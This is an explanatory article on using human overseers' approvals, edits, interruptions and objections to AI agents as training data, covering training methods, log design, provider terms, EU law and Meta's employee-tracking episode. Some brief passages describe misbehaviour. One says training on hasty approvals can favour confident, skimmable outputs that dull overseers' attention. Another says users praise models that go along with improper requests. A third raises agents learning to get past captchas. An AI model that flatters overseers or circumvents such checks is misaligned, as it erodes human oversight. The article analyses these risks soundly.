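# Human supervision of AI agents as a source of training data

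## What is a data flywheel built on human supervision?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, searching a database or sending messages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, and excludes programs that only auto-complete code. The overseer is the person who delegates work to an agent and can approve, refuse, change or stop it. Overseers usually have other things to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a double role, in which one person pursues their own goal and also supervises the system that works towards it.

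A data flywheel is a loop in which people use a product, their use yields data, and the data improve the product. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* describes it as a virtuous cycle because a better product also attracts more users, who supply more data. In a flywheel built on human supervision, the data come from overseers, who approve, refuse, or edit an agent's work, take over from the agent for a while, or write down what is wrong. Developers train the next version of the agent on these acts, and the same overseers then supervise that version.

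Suppose a company gives an agent access to its supplier invoices, purchase orders and payment system. An invoice arrives for 40 cartons at 30 euros each. The agent finds the matching order, checks the price and proposes a payment of 1,200 euros. A clerk in accounts can approve, edit or refuse the proposal. She lowers the payment to 1,140 euros because a colleague told her that two cartons arrived crushed, which isn't recorded in any file the agent can open.

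### Once round the loop

The loop starts when software records what the agent sees and does at each step as it opens files and drafts the payment. This record is called the trajectory. When the clerk responds, the software stores the proposed sum, the sum she entered and the time alongside the trajectory. Developers then select the records worth using as training examples. They train a candidate version of the agent on those records, compare it with the current version on invoices kept out of training, and release it if it does better. The clerk then supervises the new version, which may make different mistakes.

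*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory on robots and other machines, writes one turn of such a loop as a short series of operations. Without the parts that concern simulators, they come to this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B_k &= \text{Collect}(\pi_k)\\
D_{k+1} &= D_k \cup \text{Curate}(B_k)\\
\tilde{\pi} &= \text{Train}(D_{k+1})\\
\pi_{k+1} &= \text{Accept}(\tilde{\pi},\, \pi_k;\, E)
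\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current version of the agent, $B_k$ the batch of records from its use, and $D_k$ the training data gathered so far. Curate discards or repairs bad records before the batch joins the training data. Train produces a candidate, $\tilde{\pi}$, and Accept replaces the current version with the candidate only if the candidate does better on $E$, a set of test cases not used in training. Because every such decision depends on $E$, after many turns of the flywheel the surviving versions are partly those that happen to suit $E$. The monograph therefore advises developers to replace the test cases from time to time and to hold back a final set for reporting results.

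Curating the data is a large part of the labour in a data flywheel. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, ran a loop on an assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 employees of the chipmaker Nvidia. They gathered 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative. At the assistant's usual traffic of about 2,000 queries a week, that would be a rating on roughly one answer in twenty over three months. The team looked for questions that the system had sent to the wrong specialist component. An automated judge flagged 140, but only 32 of those were real errors that could be used as corrections.

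Training a model on poorly selected attempts can make it worse. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gave small language models 30 simulated shopping tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One of the judges read only the simulated customer's reaction and mistook polite resignation ("thank you so much for trying") for success. Three of the five models trained on its selections collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up performing worse (rank correlation −0.81). These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model with a bigger pool of examples may well tolerate a few bad ones. The direction of the effect is still a reason to treat selection as a separate stage of the flywheel.

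Some data flywheels update their models much more often than others. Kongsilp's models changed every night, while Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor can ship a new version about every five hours. Faster updates make careful releases more important. Shukla and colleagues recommend giving an update to a small group of users first and preparing a way to restore the old version, since a bad update to their assistant would reach the whole company.

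### Overseers and paid annotators

Developers have long trained language models on human judgement, but mostly on judgement they paid annotators to provide. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The annotator has clear instructions and time to compare the answers, and does not have to use either of them.

Unlike an annotator, the clerk has to answer for her decision. If she approves 1,200 euros, her company pays for crushed cartons, and somebody may ask her why. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference. It calls users "accountable stakeholders", who push a flawed proposal towards a correct result because they answer for that result, and who add knowledge that the model lacked. An annotator shown the same invoice could not have known about the cartons. At the Chinese company Tencent, Dong and colleagues trained a code-completion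 model on the code that programmers finally left in their files, and the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Code completion falls outside the definition of an agent, but the argument about accountability still applies.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from customer support at the lodging platform Airbnb. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, studied a system that drafts replies for support workers (the "agent" of the title is the human worker). Airbnb had previously built its training labels from old logs and simulated cases, and one update of the models took three months. In the new arrangement 40 workers labelled live cases, about 11 a day each, while they served customers. They marked which of two drafts they preferred, whether they would use it, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what information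 was missing. Reviewers then scored how well the labels agreed with what the workers actually wrote to customers:

| Label | Old logs | Live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft is better | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Whether to use it | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Whether the documents are relevant | 0.436 | 0.923 |

Updates now took weeks. The agreement scores measure whether a label fits the worker's conduct, so a worker who is consistent but wrong can still score well. The effect on the finished models was also smaller than the table might suggest. Helpfulness rose from 0.658 before training to 0.691 after training on the old kind of label and 0.713 after training on the new kind, and the test cases came from the live system, which probably favours training data from the same source. A second experiment suggests that labelling during the conversation matters most for missing information. Workers who did so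 agreed with reviewers on this label 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who labelled afterwards. The delay made almost no difference for the other labels.

Airbnb's workers filled in labels as part of the pilot, but most overseers don't. They are trying to finish their work, and whatever they leave in the log is a by-product. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents, and found that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and an approval given on that basis looks the same in the log as one given after an hour of reading. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, so the interviews don't establish how common such shortcuts are. Shukla and colleagues list related problems in the ratings they collected: few people give any, dissatisfied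 people give more, and a thumbs-down usually comes without a reason, or with the wrong one.

Supervision data are cheap and plentiful, and they reflect context that annotators lack, but they are also noisier. Zhao and colleagues used an automated judge to filter even their deliberate labels, and it removed 34.5% of the training examples for the model that writes replies.

### What training does with the records

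All the training methods in this field adjust a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$. For the agents discussed here, the policy is a language model. Given an invoice for shelving, the model might assign a probability of 0.7 to charging the office budget, 0.2 to charging the warehouse budget and 0.1 to asking the clerk. Training changes these probabilities by changing the numbers inside the model.

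The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Developers pair each situation with the action the clerk settled on, and training makes the model more likely to take that action. It does so by lowering the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps $t$ of each example. If the clerk chose the warehouse budget, that step adds 1.61 to the sum when the model gives that choice a probability of 0.2, but only 0.22 when the probability has risen to 0.8. The method treats every example as correct, so a wrong payment that the clerk approved by mistake influences the model just as a correct one does.

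A preference pair can also express that something was worse. It consists of two responses to the same request, with a mark on the better one, and the clerk's edit supplies such a pair at no extra cost: her version against the agent's. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic way to use pairs, in which developers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score $r$. They assume that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between the scores:

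$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the pairs.

A score of this kind is a reward, a number that rates an action or result and that training tries to raise. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and receives a reward, and the training program makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The reward can come from a reward model, from an automatic check, or directly from the overseer, such as +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. The method is convenient because nobody has to demonstrate the right action, but one number carries little information.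 Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that answers an arithmetic problem with 21 and gets a low score, which does not indicate whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error.

The source of the actions in the data also matters. On-policy data come from the version of the model being trained, and off-policy data come from any other source, such as an older version, another model or a person. Thinking Machines compares the two to ways of learning chess. Training off-policy on expert examples is like watching a grandmaster make excellent moves in positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing one's own games without a coach and hearing only who won. If a model trained only on expert examples makes an early mistake, it ends up in situations those examples never covered and makes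 further mistakes.

Supervision data can be on-policy, off-policy or a mix of the two. The clerk's approvals and refusals concern the agent's own proposals, so they are on-policy as long as developers use them before they update the agent. The payments she made by herself in earlier years are off-policy. Her edits and takeovers are a mix, because she chooses the action but the agent's own steps led to the situation. Like a chess coach's comments, they also show where the agent went wrong, not just how the task turned out.

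### The overseer is part of the machinery

The loop may undermine two assumptions made so far: that the clerk reads the proposals, and that the clerk can tell a good one from a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues cite an irony of automation that the researcher Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training could add to the problem. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any fluent explanation. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer even less attentive. They have not measured a whole turn of such a loop, but inattentive approval is well documented. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of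 its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, since nobody can approve every action in a long chain. This sensible policy saves overseers' attention for the cases that need it, but it adds to the problem by producing fewer records for the flywheel and giving overseers less practice.

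This can cancel the gain from a better agent if attention and skill decline fast enough. Suppose the agent gets 10 invoices in 100 wrong and the clerk catches eight. Two bad payments go out, and the developers gain eight corrections. After some rounds of training, the agent gets only four in 100 wrong, but the clerk has grown used to approving and catches one, so three bad payments go out. The log now holds one correction and 99 approvals, and three of those approvals record bad payments as examples of good work.

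## What do overseers' actions reveal, and what must be recorded?

Developers who train an agent on supervision data have to infer from an overseer's action whether the agent's work was good. A clerk who lowers an agent's proposed payment from 1,200 to 1,140 euros may have caught a miscalculation, agreed a discount by phone, or heard that some of the goods were damaged. The log shows the same two sums in each case, but only a miscalculation is a reason to train the agent to calculate differently. How much developers can learn from an action depends on which other explanations they can rule out using the log.

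### Evidence from coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed public records of overseers at work, collects sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each session alongside the code, and had agreed to make the logs public. That agreement does not settle whether anyone may train on the logs. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with 229,000 prompts (messages from a developer to the agent) and 2 million tool calls by the agents.

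In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in 45.7% of their prompts. They also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and all the work the agent does in reply. To find out how much of the work was useful, Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' changes to each file and compared the result with the commit, the version the developer saved to the project. Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in commits. Developers left out about 30%, and most of the rest was code the agent had rewritten, typically after an objection.

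These developers are early adopters of a new tool who work on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project, so the sample is not representative. The data also omit work that developers abandoned altogether, because the tool publishes a session only with a commit. An automatic judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6. The share of surviving code has risen from 44.3% in the April version, but better agents may not be the whole reason, because the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

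### Approvals, refusals and edits

An approval shows that the overseer let an action go ahead. It is good evidence that the action was right only if the overseer examined the action, which an overseer in a hurry may not have done. The approval may also cover less than the finished work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, counts "do it" as a positive signal because the user accepts the agent's plan, but the user has not yet seen the code.

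Some logged approvals and rejections are automatic. Anthropic's log format for Claude Code stores the source of each "accept" or "reject", which can be a user, a configuration file or an automatic script. Developers who drop this field could count one rule, set months ago, as hundreds of new approvals.

Even sincere approval shows only that the overseer got what they wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of chats and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Users tended to praise a model when it went along with an improper request. An employer who trains an agent on staff approvals faces a milder version of this problem if staff are pleased when the agent skips a tedious check.

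A refusal shows that the overseer did not want the proposed action, but not what was wrong with it. If the clerk refuses a payment, the agent may have picked the wrong supplier, the wrong sum or just the wrong week. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an agent that reviews proposed changes to code, along with the developers' replies. The developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, but their reasons varied with the subject:

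| Subject of the comment | Rejected as invalid | Rejected as contrary to the project's practices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code works | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| How easy the code is to maintain | 25.1% | 31.6% |

An agent trained to treat every refusal as an error would also unlearn advice that is sound in other projects. Many refusals come without a stated reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, submitted by coding agents. Of the rejected requests in its sample, 67.9% had no clear feedback. Some involved no human decision, because the coding agent Devin automatically withdraws requests that have been inactive for a while.

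An edit shows which part of the work the overseer changed and what they wanted instead, though it may reflect personal taste or private knowledge rather than an error. The parts left unedited are weaker evidence because the overseer may not have checked them. For example, a clerk can correct the sum on a payment without checking the account number. Edits by hand seem to be rare in agentic programming. In SWE-chat, developers overwrote only about 3% of the agents' code themselves. They mostly deleted it or told the agent to try again.

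### Interruptions and takeovers

An interruption shows that the overseer wanted the agent to stop, but the cause may lie several steps earlier. In SWE-chat, the call that takes the agent out of planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last tool calls before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues conclude that developers often read the finished plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code. If training penalised only the last step before the interruption, the agent would learn to avoid leaving planning mode, and the flawed plan would go uncorrected.

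Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 32% of interruptions in Claude Code supply missing context or corrections, while others come from users who already have the help they need.

In a takeover, the overseer demonstrates how to do part of the task. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each on the web with an agent that they could pause or override at any time. The 400 recordings contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. Guo and colleagues describe several reasons for stepping in:

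- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck. In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- The agent's choice went against a preference that the person had not stated. People who asked for toothpaste often named a brand only once they saw what the agent was doing.
- The website was too hard for the agent to operate, for example because of a drop-down menu or a captcha, a test meant to keep programs out.
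- The person expected a mistake, perhaps one that nobody could undo, and stepped in before it happened.

Only the mistakes in the first group clearly mean the agent should have acted differently. When a person steps in early, the log contains a correction but no error. When a person solves a captcha, not every developer would want an agent to learn to do the same.

People also differ in how readily they take over. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups. Some rarely stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some kept alternating with the agent, and some made short corrections and handed control back. The absence of a takeover is therefore less informative when the person rarely takes over. Recording whether the person hands control back also helps to distinguish a brief fix from a loss of patience. The study had only 20 participants, so the four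 groups are better read as examples of different habits than as a settled classification.

### Written objections

Written objections can include the reason that other acts leave out. Baumann and colleagues sort them into three kinds. A correction, such as "you changed the wrong file", redirects the agent or gives it missing information, so developers can learn from it what the agent should have done. A rejection, such as "undo that", refuses or reverses the work without a specific fix, so developers learn only that the overseer disapproved. A failure report, such as "I get a 404 now", states that the result does not work. It adds evidence from running the code, though the fault may lie in the user's own computer or in another program.

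The "correction" label also covers changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", where the agent may have done nothing wrong. Such messages are probably common, because developers often don't state everything they want at the start. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of messages from SWE-chat and built a simulated user who reveals requirements one at a time. The best models they tested solved about half of the tasks when given full instructions, but only about a quarter when working with the simulated user.

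In their audit of 287 failed attempts, about a third of the faults came from requirements that the agent had received and then forgotten, and another 12% from requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned. A real overseer might complain in the same words in both cases, so developers can tell the two cases apart only if they know what the agent had received before the complaint.

The messages also have to be labeled. Baumann and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read each prompt together with the conversation before it. They compared its labels with those that two researchers had agreed on for 100 prompts. The labels matched 67% of the time when the model had to choose between the three kinds of pushback and no pushback, and 79% of the time when it only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback. A larger model did somewhat better (74% and 83%) but cost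 much more to run. The figure of 45.7% is therefore a rough estimate.

The Qwen team found a much lower rate. It had a model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. The model labelled 20.0% of the engineers' replies negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral, not counting their opening requests. The users and agents differed from those in SWE-chat, and so did the labelling rules. The Qwen team told its model to choose "neutral" in doubtful cases, while Baumann and colleagues told theirs to lean towards pushback if a prompt contained words like "undo" or "wrong". Rates of pushback from different products are hard to compare unless the labelling rules match.

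*The Verification Horizon* adds a useful label for whether the user's criticism was fair. The labeling model marked about 0.8% of the negative replies as unfair to the assistant. This suggests that engineers seldom blame an agent for following their instructions correctly, but a model that reads only the conversation can't check what the engineer knew from outside it.

### Later reversals and silence

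If somebody undoes an agent's work a week later, the work may have been wrong even though the overseer approved it. This signal is useful because it does not depend on how carefully the overseer reviewed the work. But the goal may have changed in the meantime, and work that seems to have been removed sometimes survives in another form. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand and found that in eight, at least part of the code reappeared in the commit.

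Work that nobody reverses may still be flawed. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% in sessions where developer and agent shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found new security flaws at about three times the rate in commits that agents wrote almost alone (0.47 per 1,000 lines, against 0.15). Developers may have kept more of this code because they checked it less.

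Silence is the most common response and the hardest to interpret. In the projects that Lin and colleagues studied, developers replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments. They may have acted on some of the unanswered comments and never read the others.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 chats from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how often users stay silent about a failure. In 79% of the chats with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these chats consisted of a single question, so the user never wrote a second message that could have included a complaint. In longer chats the share was 50%. In a follow-up test, newer models failed less often and most of their failures were still invisible, but the test used only single questions, with no user present to react.

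An overseer who has to use the result probably objects more often than a casual chat user, but developers who count silence as approval will still label some failures as successes. Treating silence as a missing answer is safer unless the log shows that the overseer examined the work or that the work later proved sound. Overseers also choose which work to examine, so the cases they respond to are not a random sample.

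### What a usable record contains

An objection is most useful when developers also have a record of the situation and the action that prompted it, because they often use the objection after the agent has changed. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) give the example of a user who objects because an agent has committed its changes too early. If a new version of the agent waits, the objection no longer makes sense. They tested a simulated user that could send only the original user's messages. In 96.1% of its sessions with new agents, it had no fitting message at some point and either accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. Their own simulated user works from a list of what the original user wanted and the conditions under which each request arose. It was better at distinguishing agents that repeated the original mistakes from agents that avoided them, but its replies to the original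 sessions scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones.

A usable record of the clerk's edit might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the edited payment | What developers cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation as the agent saw it | Invoice and purchase order, each for 40 cartons at €30; payment rules; no delivery report | Use the case as a training example, or tell an error from missing information |
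| Proposed action and its probability | Pay €1,200; probability 0.92 | Form a preference pair; without the probability, reweight old records for a new version |
| Model version | Invoice agent, version 14 | Separate on-policy from off-policy data, or compare versions |
| What the overseer saw | Supplier, sum and order number; the clerk did not open the invoice | Work out what the decision covered |
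| Decision and time taken | Edit by the clerk in person after 50 seconds, with the note "2 cartons crushed" | Exclude standing rules and examine hasty approvals |
| Final version | Pay €1,140 | Fine-tune the agent on the corrected action |
| Later outcome | Supplier credited €60 after 12 days | Find approvals and edits that turned out to be wrong |

The record of the situation has to be a copy of what the agent saw rather than a link to the files, which can change later. If a warehouse worker files a damage report the week after the agent acts, a link would make it look as though the agent had ignored the report.

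The probability allows developers to estimate how a new version would do before the clerk has to supervise it. They give each old record a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

In the shelving invoice example, the old version had a 0.7 probability of charging the office budget and a 0.2 probability of charging the warehouse budget. If a new version reverses these probabilities, an approved charge to the warehouse budget counts 3.5 times, because the new version would make that choice 3.5 times as often, and a refused charge to the office budget counts 0.29 times. If approvals score 1 and refusals 0, the average of the weighted scores estimates the new version's approval rate. Developers who have kept the old model and the exact situation can recompute a missing probability. The method can't assess actions that the old version never took, and a few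 records with very large weights can make the estimate unreliable.

The clerk's screen limits what the decision can show. It displayed the supplier, the sum and the order number but not the bank account, so the edit is no evidence that the account was right. The time taken is a weaker clue, because the clerk may have spent most of the 50 seconds on the phone, and an experienced clerk can check a simple invoice quickly. But if a clerk approves an invoice with 40 different items in two seconds, the approval deserves suspicion.

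The clerk's note may be the most valuable part of this record. Without it, the edit looks like a 5% discount, and an agent trained on that record might deduct 5% from this supplier's invoices. From the note and the copy of the situation, developers can see that the agent calculated correctly from the information it had. They could then give it access to delivery reports, or train it to ask whether the goods arrived intact.

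## Who may train on overseers' corrections?

Three parties have different interests in the clerk's edit. The model's developer wants corrections from as many customers as possible, because they improve a product it sells to all of them. The clerk's employer also wants a better invoice agent, but may not want its suppliers' prices to help train a model that competitors use. The clerk wants fewer mistakes to fix, but may worry that her employer will judge her by the log or that a well-trained agent will replace her.

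The European Union's AI Act calls the developer the provider and the employer the deployer. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds an invoice agent for its own use can be both.

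### What providers' terms allow

Whether a provider may train on an agent session depends mainly on the type of account. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets people with Free, Pro and Max accounts choose whether Anthropic may train on their sessions, including coding sessions in Claude Code. From 8 October 2025, existing users had to make this choice to keep using Claude. Anthropic may keep new and resumed sessions for five years if the user agrees, and otherwise keeps them for 30 days. Users can change the setting later, and Anthropic does not use deleted conversations in future training.

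Under an opt-out rule in force since 24 April 2026, GitHub may train on interactions with its coding assistant Copilot from Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts. The data include "outputs accepted or modified by you", which covers approvals and edits, as well as ratings, file names and the code around the cursor. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it does not train on the stored contents of private repositories. It may, however, train on prompts and code snippets that arise while somebody works in one, which could amount to much of the code in a project in daily use.

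| | Claude, including Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | User chooses whether to allow training | Training unless the user opts out |
| Business accounts | Outside the consumer terms | No training under this policy |
| Retention | Five years with training, 30 days without | Chats on github.com: 28 days, changing to the life of the account |

Later, in August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot's chat with its cloud agent, no earlier than 28 September, and would then keep the chats for as long as the account exists. This change in retention does not affect who can opt out of training.

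When providers leave out business accounts, they lose many of the corrections from people who answer to an employer for the result. They can replace some of these with corrections from their own staff. GitHub has trained on interactions from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, and planned to add those of its own employees. It reports that users accepted more suggestions in several languages as a result, but gives no figures.

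When employees use personal rather than business accounts at work, their own privacy settings determine what happens to the employer's code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* permits Copilot for university code only through licences that the university manages. Staff who want to use a personal plan must switch off training and get written approval first.

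A customer with a business account may not be free to train on the logs either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have long barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Without such a clause, a rival could cheaply copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The clause affects supervision data because a correction usually contains the provider's output. In the clerk's case, the payment of 1,140 euros and the note about the cartons come from her, but the provider's model generated the proposal of 1,200 euros and all the steps before it.

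A clerk's employer may want to train a small model that handles only its own invoices. The exact wording of the contract determines whether that model competes with the provider's. The employer could train on only the invoice and the clerk's final payment, but it would lose the preference pair of the agent's draft and the clerk's correction. Longer documents would also still contain passages that the agent wrote and the clerk left unchanged. Alternatively, the employer could build the agent on an openly licensed model, if the licence has no similar clause.

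### Data protection law

Supervision logs almost always contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information about an identifiable person. The clerk's edit qualifies because the record shows who made it and how long she took. The invoice may qualify too, if the supplier is a sole trader. If her employer replaces the clerk's name with a number, the GDPR still applies as long as the employer can link the number back to her.

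The employer needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is doubtful at work because employees may fear the consequences of refusing, so the employer is more likely to rely on its legitimate interests. It would have to show that training requires the data and that the clerk's interests do not outweigh its own. She could still object on grounds particular to her situation. The employer must also tell her what the data are for, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them.

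An employer that keeps a log to detect fraud can't automatically use it for training. It has to check whether training is compatible with the log's original purpose, and may need a new legal basis if it isn't. It is best to settle this before training, because removing a record's influence from a finished model is harder than deleting the record from the log.

A provider that runs the agent only on the employer's instructions is a processor under the GDPR. If it also uses the log to improve its general model, it is processing the data for its own purpose and becomes a controller, with direct duties towards a clerk it has never dealt with. This may be one reason providers leave business accounts out of training, though customers' demands for confidentiality might be enough to explain it.

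### The AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. An ordinary invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

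These logs are meant to trace how the system functioned. A company can meet the requirement without recording why an overseer changed a result, and keeping a log for six months does not give it permission to train on the log.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system's design must let overseers understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. An interface with a stop button but no information about the agent's weaknesses would meet only some of these requirements.

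An employer could also come under the high-risk rules if it had an AI system use correction logs to score clerks by how often they correct the invoice agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, so the scoring system would probably qualify. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exempt some routine tools with little impact, but not systems whose output materially affects a person's rights or prospects. The scoring would also spoil the training data, because it would give clerks a reason to make needless corrections.

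These high-risk duties do not apply yet, though the GDPR already does. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and worker evaluation, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

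### Workers who train their possible replacements

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their computers to train AI. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, describes a tool that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in work-related apps. Meta said its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and needed real examples of people using them. A spokesman promised that Meta would use the data only for training and not to assess performance. He mentioned safeguards for sensitive content but did not explain what the tool left out.

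Recordings of ordinary computer use are demonstrations rather than corrections of an agent's work. But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described the larger aim as a data flywheel, in which agents would do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Meta also planned to lay off 10% of its workforce from 20 May. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* found workers anxious about the combination of monitoring and layoffs.

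Meta employees objected that the tool could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. At first they could not opt out. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that by early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition, and Meta had begun to let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption. Hale thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026). The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

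Then a Meta engineer discovered that the collected data, including private conversations, were accessible across the company. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the programme's suspension on 22 June. Two months later it was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Business Standard notes that Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

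The leak showed that employees were right to worry about privacy. Tighter access and voluntary participation could largely address that concern, but they would do little about the fear of replacement, because an agent can learn the job of someone who opted out if enough colleagues take part. There is little evidence that this has happened at Meta. The planned layoffs were to begin only a month after the announcement, so the recordings are unlikely to have caused them.

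Employers can reply that they have always learned from their staff's work. A company may ask an experienced clerk to write a manual or train a new colleague, and it usually owns what she produces on the job. But a clerk still has to follow the manual, while an agent trained on thousands of corrections may need much less human time. The people who supplied the corrections have no automatic claim to the savings.

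Data protection law gives the clerk limited help because it protects information about her, not the value of her skill. If her employer makes the records truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers them, even though an agent can still learn her job from them. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, allows member states to pass laws that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements that are more favourable too. A union could negotiate an agreement that includes payment for corrections or a guarantee of retraining.

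Employers also have a practical reason to take the objection seriously. A clerk who expects to lose her job because of the log can correct a payment and leave the note blank. She has done her work, but the developers will not learn about the crushed cartons.

### Removing personal data without losing the correction

Developers can reduce the privacy risk by removing names, account numbers and passwords before training, but sometimes the sensitive detail is what the overseer corrected. Suppose a supplier sends a letter saying its bank account has changed, but the agent proposes a payment to the old account and the clerk enters the new one. If a filter replaces every account number with the word ACCOUNT, the two versions of the payment become identical and the correction disappears. If the filter instead uses the labels ACCOUNT-1 and ACCOUNT-2 in both the payment and the letter, developers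 can still see that the agent missed the letter.

Passwords and other secrets need similar care. An overseer might stop a coding agent because it is about to publish a password. If the filter deletes the password, the interruption looks groundless, but replacing it with a label such as PASSWORD preserves the reason. Dates are easier to disguise, since shifting all the dates in a record by the same number of days keeps events in order. Sums of money are harder, since rounding to the nearest hundred turns the clerk's edit into a change from 1,200 to 1,100 euros, which no longer matches two cartons at 30 euros each.

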